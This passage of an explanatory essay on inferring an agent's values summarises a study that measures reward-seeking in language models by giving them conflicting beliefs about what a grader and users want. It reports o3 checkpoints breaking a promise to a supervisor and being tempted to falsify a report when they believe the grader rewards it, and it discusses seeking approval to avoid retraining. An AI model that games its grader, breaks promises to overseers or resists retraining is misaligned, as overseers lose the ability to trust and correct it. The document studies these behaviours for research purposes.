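Skalse and Abate make clear that these are worst cases. A model fails their test if it fails for one strange reward function, even if it works for nearly all others. Hardly anyone, for example, gets 990 units of pleasure from entering a neighbour's house and 1,000 units of pain from leaving it. Some of the results may no longer apply if the observer can limit the search to plausible values, but those limits have to be right.

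Such limits help considerably in the shock task, which involves no planning over time and is modelled with only one unknown value, κ. Suppose an agent with κ = 0.5 thinks there is a 90% chance that the shocks are real, and so charges £0.90 per shock. An observer who assumes that the agent is certain will estimate κ at 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, so a small error about the agent's beliefs causes only a small error about the agent's values. However, the same restriction prevents the model from representing other values, such as a sense of duty.

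An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. For example, if someone chooses to give a stranger 7 shocks for £10, an observer who thinks they could have refused will conclude that the person is willing to hurt a stranger for £10. But if the only alternative was 10 shocks for £15, the person gave up £5 to spare the stranger 3 shocks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites research in which this kind of error was sometimes catastrophic.

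### Changing what the agent believes

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house that only one possible hand can beat. Bob is betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to call. If she could see Bob's cards, she would act differently depending on her aim.

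An experimenter can use this method whenever two possible aims lead to the same behaviour under the agent's current beliefs but would lead to different behaviour under others. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Developers train these models partly by having an automated grader score their answers and reinforcing those that score well. A model trained this way may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do what the grader rewards. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

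Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another, while the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any model had responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and recorded whose preference they followed. They used training to teach the preferences, rather than stating them in the instructions, because a model might disbelieve the instructions or recognise a test and change its behaviour.

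Earlier attempts failed because they changed the model's belief about only one party, and the model could infer from this what another party wanted. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that changes its behaviour after learning what the grader wants may do so because it expects users to want the same thing. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences rules out this explanation.

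To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The test identified the right party in most comparisons. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame that model's training and point out that it favoured users more than the original model had. Their explanation is reasonable, but they gave it after seeing the result.

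They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that did not include safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found that it could finish the job only by breaking the promise. Two copies of the model had been taught different things about this choice. One had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

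| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. The pattern was the same in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report. In tests of coding style, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while its preferences among the other parties changed much less. The evidence that training caused this is fairly good but comes from a single training run.

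When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promises 91% of the time. An observer who had seen it only under that belief would have seen what looked like good character.

### What a change of belief leaves open

The test cannot rule out the sign reversal. The grader and OpenAI's leadership always want opposite things, so a model that serves the grader behaves exactly like one that defies the leadership. The promise task compared only these two parties, so it cannot tell the two kinds of model apart. The coding-style tests provide more evidence, because they also set the leadership against users and against European law. A model learning to defy the leadership should have increasingly sided with users and the law too, but there was no comparable shift. Even so, a model that wanted to displease the grader and always failed would still look like one that wanted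 to please it, so Højmark and colleagues have to assume, as the shock model does, that agents tend to do what they want.

The test also does not show why a model seeks the grader's approval. The model may value approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid being retrained and so protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking because they look the same while a grader is present. The two motives could lead to different behaviour once the model no longer expected the grader to have any power over it.

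The method also assumes that the training documents changed only the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after this training. In some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had learned, so a small effect could mean either that a model gave no weight to the grader's preferences or that it did not recall them. One set of documents might have been more convincing than the other, which could distort a comparison between the grader and the leadership at one stage of training but would not easily explain why the difference grew between stages. A model might also give the most weight to a party that the researchers did not include.

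Researchers could try a similar design with people. An agent who refuses money to shock a receiver may care about the receiver or may want to impress the experimenters. One group could learn that the experimenters admire people who earn as much as possible and that the receiver dreads the shocks. Another could learn that the experimenters admire restraint and that the receiver barely feels the shocks. People who care about the receiver should refuse more often in the first group, and people who want to impress the experimenters in the second. But someone would have to tell participants these things, and they might guess the purpose of the experiment, just as a language model might if it read the grader's preferences in its instructions.
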